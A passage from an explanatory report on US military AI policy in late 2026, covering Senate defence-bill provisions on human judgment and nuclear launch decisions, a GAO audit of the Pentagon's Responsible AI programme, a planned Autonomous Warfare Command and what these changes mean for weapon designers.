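A new definition would still leave out software that recommends targets to a person. Early in the Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS does not say that an AI model caused the mistake. But a model using the same data could have repeated the false label, and a hurried officer might have approved the target, as the Patriot crew approved the attack on the Tornado. Gallego asked about such software as well as about weapons, and the Senate has also tried to cover it.

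### The Senate's version of the defence bill

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. In 2026 a Senate panel approved a version that would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also forbid the use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

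The first provision repeats the directive's vaguest phrase and, as NOTUS observes, does not describe what that judgment would involve. A commander who glanced at a list of 200 targets and approved it might claim to have complied. The change would still matter in two ways. First, an official could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting the directive, because only Congress can repeal a law. Second, the bill covers the planning of attacks, so it would apply to target-ranking software that is not a weapon under the directive.

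The nuclear provision would restore a rule that Trump's June memorandum removed. A framework issued with the Biden administration's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and the "associated guidance". Putting the rule in a statute would prevent a later president from cancelling it alone.

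The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. These reports could be more useful than the general language about human judgment. Army testers knew before 2003 that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody acted on it. A committee that had read about the fault could at least have asked what the Army was doing about it. For this to work, the law would have to define an incident broadly enough to include near misses, because few accidents occur in peacetime and officials might otherwise learn of a fault only after it had killed someone.

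Kirsten Gillibrand, the Democratic senator behind some of the bill's provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". But the bill would not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz, who wants the Pentagon to keep developing these weapons, also supports a law that makes human decisions about force central.

Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December, so the Senate panel's provisions were proposals and placed no new duties on designers.

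### How projects follow the rules that already exist

A stricter rule helps only if the people building weapons follow it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined compliance with "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme grew out of the 2020 ethical principles. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets, and a 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for putting them into practice.

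The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including ones for identifying targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service.

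Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage. The tenets are guidance, so a project can depart from them without breaking Directive 3000.09.

NPR also reports that six of the ten teams had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. This may be a good sign, since every such system has risks and testers are supposed to find them. It is more worrying that three of the ten officials could not say whether anyone would monitor the systems, because the June memorandum defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct.

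The office in charge of Responsible AI could employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and address the staff shortage. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

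The meaning of Responsible AI has also changed. The phrase once referred mainly to the Pentagon's duties, but GAO reports that under the January 2026 strategy it also includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend.

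According to the same audit, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who oversees Responsible AI, reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told senators in May that the directive needed updating, and he holds one of the three votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. The arrangement may speed up decisions, but it puts one official in charge of both promoting new technology and much of the work of checking it.

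### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Combatant commands direct forces from several armed services, but this one would also have some of the powers of a service. Each service would create its own branch of the command, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

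The announcement followed another reorganisation that summer. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's order for a single manager of uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who would report directly to senior leaders.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an instruction of 30 November that gives the team creating the command until the end of December to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress, until 7 January to send the president a choice of commander, and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly working. Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind, but the instruction suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

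Despite its name, the command's official mission is mainly about producing large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than you do. If an attacker's drone costs $50,000 and the defender needs a $1 million missile to stop it (invented prices), the attacker wins the exchange even when every drone fails. A remotely piloted drone can do this as well as one that chooses its own targets.

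A shortage of operators may still push the command towards more autonomy. A unit with 500 drones and 50 trained operators cannot steer them all by hand. Software could fly the drones while each operator chooses targets for ten, which would keep the weapons semi-autonomous. That works if the targets appear gradually, but if they all appear within a minute, each operator has six seconds per drone, and commanders will be tempted to let the software choose.

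The command could also improve control. It could give drones from different manufacturers the same screens and safety switches, train specialist operators and keep them in the job, and collect accident reports in one place. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked most of these. Whether the new command provides them depends on how Hegseth and Congress measure its success. A commander judged only on the number of drones delivered would have little reason to spend money on training, safety switches or accident reports.

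### What has changed for designers

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the design of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" policy for AI suppliers | Ordered in January | Removes limits set by suppliers, not those set by the Pentagon |
| Ban on suppliers disabling or altering AI systems | In the June memorandum | Requires designs that a supplier cannot switch off or change without approval |
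| Requirement that AI systems be controllable | In the June memorandum, with no measurable standard | Could exclude weapons that nobody can monitor, if officials read it strictly |
| Rewrite of Directive 3000.09 | Overdue, with no published text | None so far, but it could change any of the Pentagon's own limits |
| Senate provisions on human judgment and testing | Not law | Would make some existing safeguards harder to remove |
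| Auditors' recommendations on Responsible AI | Accepted but not carried out by 22 October | None directly, since they concern staff and coordination |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned to start work by October 2027 | None directly, though large orders may increase demand for autonomy |

A company designing a drone to hunt for tanks therefore faces nearly the same Pentagon rules as it did in 2023, including limits on time and area and two rounds of senior approval. The main new requirement is that no supplier can disable the drone or secretly alter its software. The company also has to plan for a directive that may change before the second approval. It would be wise to build in the time and area limits now, because they cost little at this stage and commanders will want them even if the Pentagon stops requiring them.
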